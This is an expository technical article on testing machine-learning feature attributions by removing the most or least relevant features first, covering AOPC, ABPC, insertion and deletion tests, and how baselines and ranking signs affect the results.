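# Testing feature attributions by removing the most or least relevant features first

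## What a feature attribution claims and how removing features can check it

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph or each column of a loan application, a number for how much it mattered to the prediction. People use attributions to debug models and to look for hidden bias. Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree about the same prediction, so users need a way to tell good attributions from bad ones. A common test, called the guided perturbation experiment, is to remove features from the input in order of their supposed importance and record how the model's output changes.

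An input is a list of $d$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. A classifier turns it into one output per class, and an attribution explains one of these outputs, the score $s(x)$. The score is usually the probability of the class or its logit, the unbounded number from which the model computes the probability. The attribution is a list, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_d)$, with one relevance value per feature. The values can be positive or negative (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025, in the review *Unifying VXAI*). A positive value marks evidence for the class, a negative value marks evidence against it, and the size gives the strength of the evidence. "Evidence for" has two meanings. Some attributions describe how the score responds to a small increase in a feature, while others describe how much the feature's departure from a reference value adds to the score.

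Six methods appear often in experiments on removal tests. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) presents most of them in a common notation.

- The gradient is the simplest. The relevance of feature $i$ is the partial derivative $\partial s / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes when the feature changes slightly.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients of the noisy copies, which is meant to make the heatmap less speckled.
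- Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, often all zeros, to the real input. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by $x_i - x'_i$. The relevances then add up to $s(x) - s(x')$, a property known as completeness.
- Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. The relevance of a feature is the average change in the score when the feature joins a subset of the others, with fixed weights over all subsets. The number of subsets doubles with every extra feature, so in practice most software approximates them.
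- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts from the score and passes it back through the network. Each neuron gets a share in proportion to what it fed into the layer above, and the total stays the same from layer to layer.
- LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients of the linear model are the relevances.

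### Why there is no answer key

Researchers can rarely check an attribution against the correct one. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that this would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, and anyone who knew that would have little need for the attribution. Researchers therefore use indirect measures of faithfulness, meaning how well an attribution reflects what the model computes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about the same explanation.

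Checking whether the relevant pixels fall inside a human-drawn outline of the object is not a valid test of an attribution, because a classifier may rightly use pixels outside the outline. In the experiments of Bach and colleagues with handwritten digits, some of the strongest evidence for a 3 lay in the blank area on its left, where an 8 would have ink. Their image classifier for aeroplanes seemed to draw on the blue sky. Both attributions would have scored worse against an outline of the digit or the plane, even though they reflected what the model did.

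Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that when two methods disagree, there is usually no answer to which is correct, because each method builds in its own assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent or what to compare the input with. Such disagreement is normal. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. This argument rules out the idea of one true attribution, but any particular consequence that an attribution has for the model's behaviour can still be tested, and removal tests depend on that.

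In practice, many people have judged attributions just by looking at the heatmap. Jacovi and Goldberg gave the reason for distrusting this habit in 2020, when they distinguished plausibility, which is how far an explanation satisfies people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) calls this distinction foundational. An explanation can have either property without the other. A strange heatmap may come from a bad attribution of a good model, or from a good attribution of a model that has learned something strange. A sensible heatmap may come from a bad attribution that happens to highlight the object while the model relies on something else. Dembinsky and colleagues set out the four combinations of sound or flawed model with sound or flawed explanation,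 and a viewer who trusts plausibility reaches the right conclusion in only one of them.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that visual inspection can be a poor way to judge attributions. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing the networks had learned remained. A faithful attribution should change beyond recognition. The plain gradient did change, but guided backpropagation, a variant that drops negative signals on the way back, gave practically the same heatmap throughout. With integrated gradients, the signs of the relevances were scrambled almost at once, yet the outline of a photographed bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. This is partly because the method multiplies by the input, which carries the shape of the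 picture into the heatmap whatever the network does. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced images strikingly similar to those of some attribution methods.

Newer methods still have this problem. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), feature attribution and several later techniques for studying networks can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

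### The idea of the removal test

Anyone who can run the model can check an attribution by removing features from the input. Removing the few features said to carry most of the evidence for a class should lower its score a lot, while removing features said to carry almost none should change it little. One ranks the features by their attributed relevance, replaces the top feature with a baseline value such as zero or the dataset mean, and runs the model again. Then one replaces the second feature as well, and so on down the ranking. If the attribution is good, the score should fall fast in this order, called most relevant first (MoRF), and slowly in the reverse order, least relevant first (LeRF).

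The procedure needs no human judgement of the heatmap and no access to the model's weights beyond what the attribution itself requires. It tests only how the attribution ranks the features, not the relevance values themselves, so doubling every value would give the same result. Most models cannot accept an input with a missing feature, so "removing" a feature usually means replacing it with something else.

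Bach and colleagues ran an early form of the test, now known as pixel flipping, in the paper that introduced LRP. They used a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, and the 1,011 threes and 983 fours in the test set. White was coded as −1 and black as 1, so they removed a pixel by multiplying it by −1. The average prediction for the right digit dropped sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest relevance first, but declined very slowly when they began with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero. They also flipped only blank pixels, again in order of relevance, and the threes turned into eights, as the heatmaps had suggested.

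This is easy with digits, because nearly every pixel is either black or white and flipping it clearly destroys what was there. Bach and colleagues admitted that the task mildly favoured their method. They also foresaw that photographs would be harder, because a grey box hides a flower but does little to hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

Later in 2015, Samek, Binder and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They called it region perturbation and named the order "most relevant first". They divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and overwrote the patches with random values, starting with the most relevant and stopping after 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image. They did this ten times per image to even out the randomness, on 5,040 images from each of three collections. They also compared every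 heatmap with a random order of patches, because overwriting that much of a photograph will often lower the score wherever the patches lie.

LRP lowered the score most on all three collections. A heatmap made from the size of the gradient did worse than random order on one of them, which held images unlike those the classifier had trained on. The team included the inventors of LRP, though they used unmodified classifiers that other researchers had trained. Samek and colleagues said that the gradient addresses a slightly different problem, since it describes the effect of small changes and the test makes large ones. Its poor result is therefore weaker evidence against the gradient than the ranking suggests.

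### Guided and unguided tests

Pixel flipping and region perturbation are guided tests, in which the experimenter uses the attribution to choose which features to remove and in what order. In an unguided test, the experimenter perturbs features at random, uses the attribution to predict how much the score will change, and compares the prediction with the actual change. This tests the relevance values as well as their order.

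Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, arrived at an unguided test because a guided one had given them a mixed answer. For a handwritten zero they compared integrated gradients with occlusion, which measures the relevance of each pixel by removing that pixel alone. Over the first 20 or so removals the pixels that occlusion had picked moved the score more. After that, integrated gradients was ahead. Ancona and colleagues concluded that occlusion describes features well one at a time and integrated gradients describes them better in groups. To examine this systematically they defined a property for groups of every size. An attribution satisfies Sensitivity-N if, for every subset $S$ of exactly $N$ features,

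$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = s(x) - s(x_{S \to x'}),$$

where $x_{S \to x'}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to their baseline values. In words, the relevances of any $N$ features add up to the drop in the score when all $N$ disappear together. With $N = d$ this is completeness. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction.

No attribution can satisfy Sensitivity-$N$ for every $N$ on every model. For example, if the score is $x_1 x_2$, with both features at 1 and a baseline of zero, removing either feature lowers the score by 1, so Sensitivity-1 requires $a_1 = a_2 = 1$. But removing both also lowers it by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires $a_1 + a_2 = 1$. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied, including integrated gradients and a version of LRP, satisfy the property for all $N$ only if the model behaves linearly.

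They therefore measured how close each method comes to it. For each $N$, they drew 100 random subsets of $N$ features per input and computed the correlation between the summed relevances and the actual drops, averaged over about a thousand inputs. The correlation for occlusion fell steadily as $N$ grew in every experiment, and the other methods were better suited to large subsets. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods gave the same results, with almost perfect correlations, which suggests that the network was close to linear.

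Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error and allowed any kind of random perturbation. Let $I$ be the amount subtracted from the input, itself a random list of $d$ numbers. The Infidelity of an attribution is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top} a - \big(s(x) - s(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right].$$

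The term $I^{\top} a$ is the predicted drop, found by multiplying each feature's change by its relevance and adding up the products. The inner bracket is the actual drop. A lower value of the formula is better. As written, the formula suits attributions that measure an effect per unit of change, like the gradient. An attribution that already contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$ needs an adjustment.

The attribution that minimises Infidelity depends on the choice of $I$, and Yeh and colleagues worked it out for several choices. If $I$ changes one feature by a vanishingly small amount, the best attribution is the gradient. If $I$ removes random subsets of features with particular weights, the best attribution, once multiplied by the input, is the Shapley value. So a low Infidelity means that an attribution predicts the effect of one kind of perturbation, and another method could score better under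 a different kind. For images, they preferred to remove whole squares, since removing scattered pixels affects the model little when their neighbours remain.

Random sampling also takes a lot of computation. For skin-lesion images, Iselborn and colleagues used 640 model evaluations to estimate Infidelity reliably, which took about 82 minutes on average on a data-centre graphics processor. Their own guided test used 40 evaluations, took about ten minutes, and gave the same result each time.

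Guided tests are by far the larger family, but for years they had no common name. The VXAI review (short for "evaluation of explainable AI") by Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and called one of them "guided perturbation fidelity". That group includes metrics from 75 publications, compared with 10 for the unguided group. Its tests differ in how many features they remove at a time and in how they combine the results into one number. Some start from a blank input and add features instead. An online version of the framework, maintained by the German research centre DFKI, treats adding the most relevant features first as equivalent to removing the least relevant first.

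Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, have since trained a network to produce attributions that do as well as possible on the curves from these tests, and they report good results on other measures too. They still describe verifying attributions as an open research question, and they explicitly assume that doing well on these curves is desirable.

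## The two removal orders and the curves they produce

A guided perturbation experiment turns an attribution into a ranking of the features, and the ranking into two curves that show how the score changes as features disappear. For an input $x$ with $d$ features, the procedure is:

1. Compute the attribution for the score $s(x)$ and sort the features from most to least relevant. Call them $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_d$ in that order. The ranking stays fixed from here on.
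2. Record the score of the unaltered input.
3. Replace $r_1$ with its baseline value, run the model on the result and record the score.
4. Replace $r_2$ as well and record the score again. Continue down the ranking for $L$ steps, which may cover all the features or only some of them.
5. Return to the unaltered input and remove features from the bottom of the ranking upwards, starting with $r_d$.
6. Do this for many inputs and average the scores at each step.

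Steps 2 to 4 produce the MoRF curve and step 5 produces the LeRF curve. As the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) points out, a curve can describe a single prediction or, averaged over a dataset, the attribution method in general. Samek and colleagues wrote the two orders as recursions. If $g(x, r)$ is the input $x$ after the replacement method has overwritten feature $r$, then both orders start from $x^{(0)} = x$ and continue with

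$$x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}_{\text{MoRF}},\, r_k\big), \qquad x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}_{\text{LeRF}},\, r_{d+1-k}\big).$$

Suppose a credit model has four features, A, B, C and D, which add 4, 2, 1 and −3 to the score. The score is 4, and it is 0 when all four features have their baseline values. Suppose also that the attributions equal these contributions. MoRF removes A, B, C and D in turn, and the score goes from 4 to 0, −2, −3 and finally 0. LeRF removes them in reverse order, and the score goes from 4 to 7, 6, 4 and finally 0. It rises at first because D's contribution is negative.

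### From curves to single numbers

Iselborn and colleagues call the effect of a single step the prediction change (PC), the score after the step minus the score before it:

$$\mathrm{PC}_k = s\big(x^{(k)}\big) - s\big(x^{(k-1)}\big).$$

In the example, the MoRF steps change the prediction by −4, −2, −1 and +3. The total is −4, and it would be the same for any removal order, because a complete run always goes from the original score to the baseline score. The total drop therefore does not depend on the attribution, so the test looks at how early the drop comes.

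The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) measures this for the MoRF order. It is the average distance between the original score and the curve:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} s(x) - s\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big) \right\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over inputs. In the example the distances are 0, 4, 6, 7 and 4, so the AOPC is 21/5 = 4.2. A higher value is better. AOPC already favours early drops, because a drop at the first step lowers every later point on the curve as well, while a drop at the last step lowers only one point. Some papers report the area under the MoRF curve instead, in which case a lower value is better.

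The area between the perturbation curves (ABPC) uses both orders:

$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} s\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\big) - s\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big) \right\rangle.$$

The gaps in the example are 0, 7, 8, 7 and 0, so their average is 22/5 = 4.4. This average gap, sometimes scaled differently, is also called the degradation score or symmetric relevance gain.

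Unlike AOPC, ABPC has a natural zero. Reversing a random ranking gives another random ranking, so the expected ABPC of random relevances is zero for any model and any replacement method. Exactly reversing the correct ranking negates its ABPC, here giving −4.4. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, give these properties as reasons for not relying on the MoRF curve alone. Without the other curve for comparison, the MoRF curve of a random ranking can slope down plausibly, and that of a reversed ranking merely looks poor, although a user could fix the ranking by reversing it. The paper also describes a case in which the replacement method was so disruptive that the predicted class's probability fell from 1 to 0 within two steps in either order. There, the MoRF curve looked excellent, but the gap between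 the curves was close to zero.

ABPC treats a gap at the first step like a gap at the fortieth. Šimić, Sabol and Veas (2022), in *Perturbation Effect*, argued from experiments on time series that a measure must take the low-relevance features into account, and their work is also the origin of a weighted ABPC, which they call the Decaying Degradation Score. Let $\ell_i$ and $m_i$ be the scores at point $i$ of the LeRF and MoRF curves, each with $n$ points. Then

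$$\mathrm{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - m_i)\left(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\right)^3.$$

With five points, as in the example, the weights fall quickly, from 0.512 for the first removal to 0.216 for the second, 0.064 for the third and 0.008 for the last. The first removal therefore accounts for 64% of the weight after the starting point. The weighted average of the gaps is 7.2, well above the plain ABPC of 4.4, because the curves separate immediately. The 2025 version divides the sum by its largest possible value, which keeps the result between −1 and 1 when the score is a probability. Values near 1 are rare because a value of 1 would require one feature to decide the prediction alone and the attribution to rank that feature first.

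An average over inputs can also hide that an attribution method works for one class and fails for another. The Perturbation Effect Size therefore uses only the sign of each input's weighted ABPC. It is the share of inputs with a positive value minus the share with a negative one, so 80 positive and 20 negative values in 100 inputs give 0.6. Šimić and colleagues combine the two measures by taking the harmonic mean of their absolute values, or zero if their signs differ. Because of the absolute values, a method that reverses the ranking every time scores as high as one that ranks correctly, so the user has to check the sign separately.

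### What each order tests

MoRF tests whether the prediction depends on the top-ranked features. If the score stays high after they are removed, it did not, at least while the other features could take their place. LeRF tests whether the top-ranked features are sufficient for the prediction. Only those features remain near the end of a LeRF run, so if the score is still high, they can support the prediction on their own. DFKI calls the two properties correctness and completeness, while papers on language models call them comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

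The start of a LeRF curve shows only that the model can do without the lowest-ranked features, so what LeRF can show depends on how far the run goes. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) stop after removing 15% of the pixels, to avoid images too unlike those the model was trained on. Because 85% of the image still remains, a high LeRF score is little evidence that the top few pixels would be enough. The weighted ABPC has a similar bias, because it gives the most weight to the steps at which LeRF has removed only the least relevant features.

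When the score is a plain sum of contributions, needing a feature and getting by on it come to the same thing. The score without the top $k$ features and the score with only those $k$ features then always add up to the same number:

$$s\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big) + s\big(x^{(d-k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\big) = s(x) + s(x'),$$

where $x'$ is the baseline input. In the example, MoRF gives −2 after two removals, LeRF gives 6 after two, and the sum is 4. Anyone who has one complete curve can work out the other. The two orders provide separate information only if the features interact, for instance if either of two features would be enough alone.

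### Inserting features instead of deleting them

Starting from a blank input and inserting the most relevant features first produces the same inputs as LeRF deletion, in reverse order. An input with the top $k$ features in place and the others at baseline is the same as one with the bottom $d-k$ features deleted. In the example, inserting A, B, C and D into the blank input gives 0, 4, 6, 7, 4, which is the LeRF curve read from right to left, so the area under the curve is the same. Likewise, inserting the least relevant features first matches MoRF deletion.

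This equivalence holds only if both procedures use the same replacement method, follow the same ranking, and run to the end. If both stop after 15% of the pixels, insertion covers only images that are at least 85% blank and deletion covers only images that are at least 85% intact, so they have no inputs in common. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) finds identical areas for removing and adding features when attributions give one value per feature. Its own method also gives values to combinations of present and absent features, so removal and addition can use different orders and no longer share a ranking.

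Møller and colleagues state the equivalence as a formula in which, with a single replacement method, the area under the insertion curve equals one minus the area under the deletion curve. The formula relies on their definition of the deletion curve, which removes the least relevant features first and plots how much similarity to the original output is lost. It does not apply in most other papers, where "deletion" means removing the most relevant features first. Readers comparing deletion results from two papers should therefore check the removal order first.

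The best-known deletion and insertion tests meet neither condition. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced them along with an attribution method of the same name, which blacks out random parts of an image many times and credits the pixels that were visible when the score was high. The deletion test sets the most relevant pixels to zero first, so it is a MoRF test with a black replacement. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the most relevant pixels first, so it corresponds to a LeRF test with a blurred replacement. Subtracting one area from the other does not give an ABPC, because the two tests differ in both order and replacement.

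Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred background for insertion because it avoids sharp outlines, which can mislead the classifier. For example, it may classify an oval patch of pixels on a plain background as a balloon. They did not use blurring for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. On ImageNet photographs with the ResNet50 network, RISE had an area under the deletion curve of 0.108 (lower is better) and an area under the insertion curve of 0.727 (higher is better). The weakest of the four methods tested, which slides a grey window over the image, scored 0.142 and 0.662. Both tests ranked the four methods in the same order, on this network and on a second one.

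*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that RISE does especially well on insertion, while the paper's own method leads on deletion. It recommends deletion because deletion starts from the real image and insertion from an arbitrary one. That is a good reason if the early steps decide the result. The starting point matters much less for a complete curve, which covers every step between the real image and the blank one in either direction.

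### Signed or absolute relevance

In the credit example, D lowers the score by 3, so its rank depends on whether "relevant" refers to signed or absolute value. Ranking by signed value gives the order A, B, C, D. Ranking by absolute value, which ignores whether a feature counts for or against the class, gives A, D, B, C. Both rankings come from the same correct attribution, but they produce very different curves.

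| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed ranking, MoRF | 4 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Signed ranking, LeRF | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Absolute ranking, MoRF | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute ranking, LeRF | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

With the absolute ranking, the ABPC falls from 4.4 to 0.8 and the AOPC from 4.2 to 2.4. After two removals, the LeRF curve lies below the MoRF curve. Both metrics fall although nothing is wrong with the attribution, because they are higher when the score falls in the MoRF order, and removing strong evidence against the class makes the score rise.

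Other measures suit the absolute ranking better. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) removes the least relevant pixels first and plots the size of the change in the output, whether it is an increase or a decrease, so a lower curve is better. In the example, the absolute ranking removes C first, which changes the score by 1, while the signed ranking removes D first, which changes it by 3. Over the whole run, the absolute ranking does slightly better, with an average change of 1.6 compared with 1.8 for the signed ranking.

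An experimenter therefore has to define "most relevant" before the test and choose a measure that fits the definition. A test of which features support the class should use the signed ranking and the signed change in score. A test of which features affect the score at all should use absolute values for both. Published tests do not always do this. Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, rank regions of a scan by signed Shapley values, so a region with a strongly negative value counts as least relevant in their curves, but when they discuss the heatmaps, they describe strongly negative values as a sign of high relevance.

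The definition matters just as much when comparing attribution methods that treat signs differently. A method that outputs only magnitudes cannot rank evidence against the class last, and it may score worse than a signed method under MoRF for that reason alone.

### Step size, score and scale

Removing one pixel at a time from a photograph with 50,000 pixels would take 50,000 model evaluations per order. Most experimenters therefore remove features in groups. Iselborn and colleagues use 20 steps, each removing one feature from their credit data or a large batch of pixels from their skin images. For time series, Šimić and colleagues recommend removing regions of 2% to 5% of the input. The curves do not reflect the order of features within a group. If the credit example removed two features at a time, swapping A and B would leave both curves unchanged.

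Each group also needs its own relevance, usually the sum or average of its members' values, so strong evidence for and against the class can cancel out within a group. The shape of the groups can affect the result more than the attribution does, as Brioso and colleagues found with a network that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen in body scans. They divided the scans into whole organs, regular blocks, or blocks cut along organ boundaries. They measured how well the network's outline matched its original one, which gave an ABPC of 0.84 for regular blocks, 0.15 for whole organs and 0.20 for the cut blocks. Brioso and colleagues attribute much of this difference to regular blocks that contained part of the tissue the network was supposed to outline, because removing such a block destroys the prediction directly. They say comparing the three divisions is not entirely fair, and they tested only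 eight scans.

The choice between logit and probability also changes the curves. Gevaert and colleagues use logits. Iselborn and colleagues compute the attribution for the logit but draw the curves with the probability, following common practice. Near 0 or 1, the probability changes little even when the logit changes a lot. If the score in the credit example is the logit of a yes-or-no classifier, removing D raises the logit from 4 to 7, the largest rise in the experiment, but raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.999. A test on probabilities would barely reflect that the attribution had found the evidence against the class. With more than two classes, a probability also depends on the logits of the other classes, so it can fall because another class's logit has risen.

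Raw areas are hard to compare when scores have different ranges. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) rescales each curve so that the original input has the value 1 and the fully altered input 0. Brioso and colleagues do much the same. For regular blocks, their ABPC was 0.005 with one score and 0.84 with another before rescaling, and 0.83 and 0.84 after. For a score that tracks false alarms, rescaling reversed the order of the three divisions, moving regular blocks from the highest ABPC to the lowest.

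Rescaled curves do not always stay between 0 and 1. In the credit example, the signed LeRF curve would rise to 1.75 after D is removed, and the rescaled ABPC would be 1.1. The divisor also varies between papers. Samek and colleagues divide by the number of steps plus one, which gives the 4.4 in the example, while Brioso and colleagues divide by the number of steps, which would give 5.5.

### Controls

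A score usually falls once enough of the input is gone, whatever the order, so an AOPC means little without a random ranking's AOPC for comparison. In the credit example, a random order lowers the score by 1 per step on average and has an expected AOPC of 2, so the absolute ranking's 2.4 is only slightly better. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) plotted three curves for LRP, with the highest-ranked pixels first, a random order and the lowest-ranked pixels first. The score fell fastest with the highest-ranked pixels first, as it should for a useful attribution.

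In experiments by Srinivas and colleagues, random rankings, which serve as the control, did about as well as real attributions under MoRF. The 2019 paper on network pruning cites this result as its reason for using LeRF. A likely cause of the result is that removing almost any pixels disturbs the network enough to lower the score.

For images, random rankings are easy to beat. The content of a photograph tends to lie along edges, so a ranking by edge strength can beat a random one without using any information about the model. Iselborn and colleagues therefore include an edge detector among their controls for skin images, along with relevances drawn at random from a normal distribution. An attribution that beats the random control but not the edge detector may reflect only the image. DFKI's catalogue also lists more elaborate controls, such as models trained on random labels and inputs with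 deliberately added irrelevant features.

Control heatmaps can expose a bad test as well as a bad attribution. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) used a set of them to check whether several measures, including insertion and deletion, gave sensible results. Only the paper's own proposed measure passed every check.

### The experiments of Samek and colleagues

AOPC and ABPC both date from the 2015 paper by Samek and colleagues that extended pixel flipping to photographs. They used scenes from SUN397 and MIT Places, and images mostly of objects from the ImageNet competition. A single network trained on MIT Places classified both sets of scenes. They explained the class the network predicted, so they needed no correct labels. They filled each patch with uniformly random colours so that a region would count as relevant only if arbitrary changes to it lowered the score. Two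 such runs took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation.

Deconvolution, which projects the network's internal activity back onto the image, ranked second to LRP in AOPC, and the size of the gradient ranked last. All the methods beat random order by less on the scenes than on the ImageNet photographs. Samek and colleagues explained that a cluttered scene contains evidence for its class almost everywhere, so the order of removal matters less.

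The comparison mixed signed and unsigned rankings. For the gradient and deconvolution, the team combined each pixel's three colour channels into an unsigned magnitude. For LRP, they summed the channels and kept the sign. Pixels that were evidence against the class could therefore come last in the LRP ranking, but might come early in the other two, where removing them would raise the score. This gave LRP an advantage under MoRF unrelated to how well it located the relevant regions.

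Samek and colleagues also compared the heatmaps' file sizes, reasoning that a good heatmap highlights little beyond the relevant regions and so compresses well. LRP heatmaps averaged 154 to 155 kilobytes as PNG files, deconvolution heatmaps 164 to 167, and gradient heatmaps 177 to 183. This order matches the AOPC ranking, but a clean heatmap can still misrepresent the model.

They also tracked a small network as it trained on CIFAR-10 images and found that its AOPC rose with its accuracy. They saw this as a possible way to judge a network without labelled data. The result also means that AOPC depends on the model as well as the attribution, so values from different models do not show which attribution is better.

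The appendix defines LeRF and ABPC, which Samek and colleagues introduced to choose a replacement method while keeping the attribution fixed. Using LRP on the SUN397 images, they compared four ways to overwrite a patch: uniformly random colours, random colours that match the statistics of real photographs, the average colour at each position, and a blur. They scored the images by the output of the network's last linear layer.

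Blurring hardly lowered the score, even when applied to the most relevant patches, and replacing patches with average colours did not lower it abruptly either. The two random methods produced much larger ABPC values. They also lowered the score more in the LeRF order, where it should have changed little, but the MoRF curve fell so much further that the gap still widened. Samek and colleagues therefore described ABPC as a measure of the attribution, the function that supplies the score, and the replacement method together. A difference in ABPC between two attributions is evidence about the attributions only if the scoring function and replacement method are the same.

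## Why the attribution and the perturbation must point in the same direction

In the credit example, each feature's relevance equalled what the feature added to the score compared with its baseline value. Replacing the feature with that value removes exactly this amount, so the removal test suited the attribution. Many attributions measure something else. The gradient, for example, gives the effect of a small increase in a feature, but replacing a feature with its baseline value may either increase or decrease the feature. If the replacement increases it, an attribution that describes the model perfectly can get the worst possible test result.

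### Local and baseline-oriented attributions

Ancona and colleagues explained the difference with an investor whose capital in ten years will be $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts in two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second, the first will produce 105,000 dollars and the second only 10,000. The two rankings are opposite but both correct, because the derivatives measure the effect of adding a dollar, while the totals measure the contribution of the money already invested.

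The derivatives are a local attribution, which describes how the score responds to small changes around the input. If $\delta$ is a small change, then

$$s(x + \delta) \approx s(x) + \sum_i a_i \delta_i .$$

The amounts produced are a baseline-oriented attribution, which describes how much each feature adds to the score by having the value $x_i$ instead of the baseline value $x'_i$. For the investor, the baseline is to have invested nothing. For a linear model, $s(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$, the two kinds are

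$$a_i^{\text{local}} = w_i, \qquad a_i^{\text{baseline}} = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i).$$

The local attribution and the baseline-oriented relevance differ by the factor $x_i - x'_i$. This factor is negative when the feature lies below its baseline value, so the two attributions can have opposite signs. The factor also changes the units. A local attribution is measured in score per unit of the feature, so recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its gradient by 1,000 and may move it to the top of the ranking, while its baseline-oriented relevance stays the same.

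The factor appears in methods for nonlinear models too. Ancona and colleagues showed that gradient × input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and a version of LRP all multiply the input, or its distance from the baseline, by some kind of slope. Gradient × input uses the slope at the input itself. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on the baseline input. For occlusion, the slope is the average derivative as one feature moves from zero to its actual value while the others stay fixed.

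The literature has several names for this distinction. Ancona and colleagues called the two kinds local and global. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) calls them sensitivity and salience methods. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) uses the word "attribution" only for the baseline-oriented kind, so under its definition the gradient is not an attribution. Iselborn and colleagues chose "baseline-oriented" because "global" usually refers to explanations of a whole model.

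A method's name does not always show whether it is local or baseline-oriented. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) treats eight methods as linear approximations of the model, each fitted to a different set of altered inputs. On a linear model, the methods that add noise to the features recover the weights $w_i$. Those that shrink the features or switch them off recover $w_i x_i$, the baseline-oriented attribution for a baseline of zero. LIME is in the second group if it switches features off, but a variant that adds Gaussian noise is in the first. Iselborn and colleagues count LIME as local, although their version for images replaces patches with an average colour, which makes it baseline-oriented by this analysis.

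### How the baseline sets the expected sign

In a linear model, replacing feature $i$ changes the score by

$$\mathrm{PC}_i = w_i\,(x'_i - x_i).$$

A positive weight means that raising the feature raises the score. Replacing the feature with a baseline value therefore lowers the score if the baseline is below the actual value and raises it if the baseline is above. Both changes are consistent with the gradient, but under the MoRF order only a fall in the score counts in the gradient's favour.

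Take the model $s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$ and the input $x = (-1, -1, 2)$, with a baseline of zero for every feature. The score is 3. The gradient is $(2, -3, 1)$, which ranks the features $x_1$, $x_3$, $x_2$. Multiplying each weight by its input gives $(-2, 3, 2)$, which ranks them $x_2$, $x_3$, $x_1$, the reverse order.

| Ranking | MoRF curve | LeRF curve | ABPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, 5, 3, 0 | 3, 0, −2, 0 | −2.5 |
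| Weight × input | 3, 0, −2, 0 | 3, 5, 3, 0 | +2.5 |

The first MoRF step for the gradient changes $x_1$ from −1 to 0. The score rises by 2, as a derivative of 2 predicts for an increase of one unit. But the rise counts against the gradient, and its final result is worse than zero, the expected result for a random ranking.

It is in fact the lowest ABPC possible for this model and input. Write $c_i = w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ for the contribution of feature $i$, and $r_j$ for the feature at rank $j$. The feature $r_j$ is missing from the last $d+1-j$ points of the MoRF curve and from the last $j$ points of the LeRF curve. Each absence lowers that curve by $c_{r_j}$, so for a complete run

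$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{j=1}^{d} (d+1-2j)\, c_{r_j}.$$

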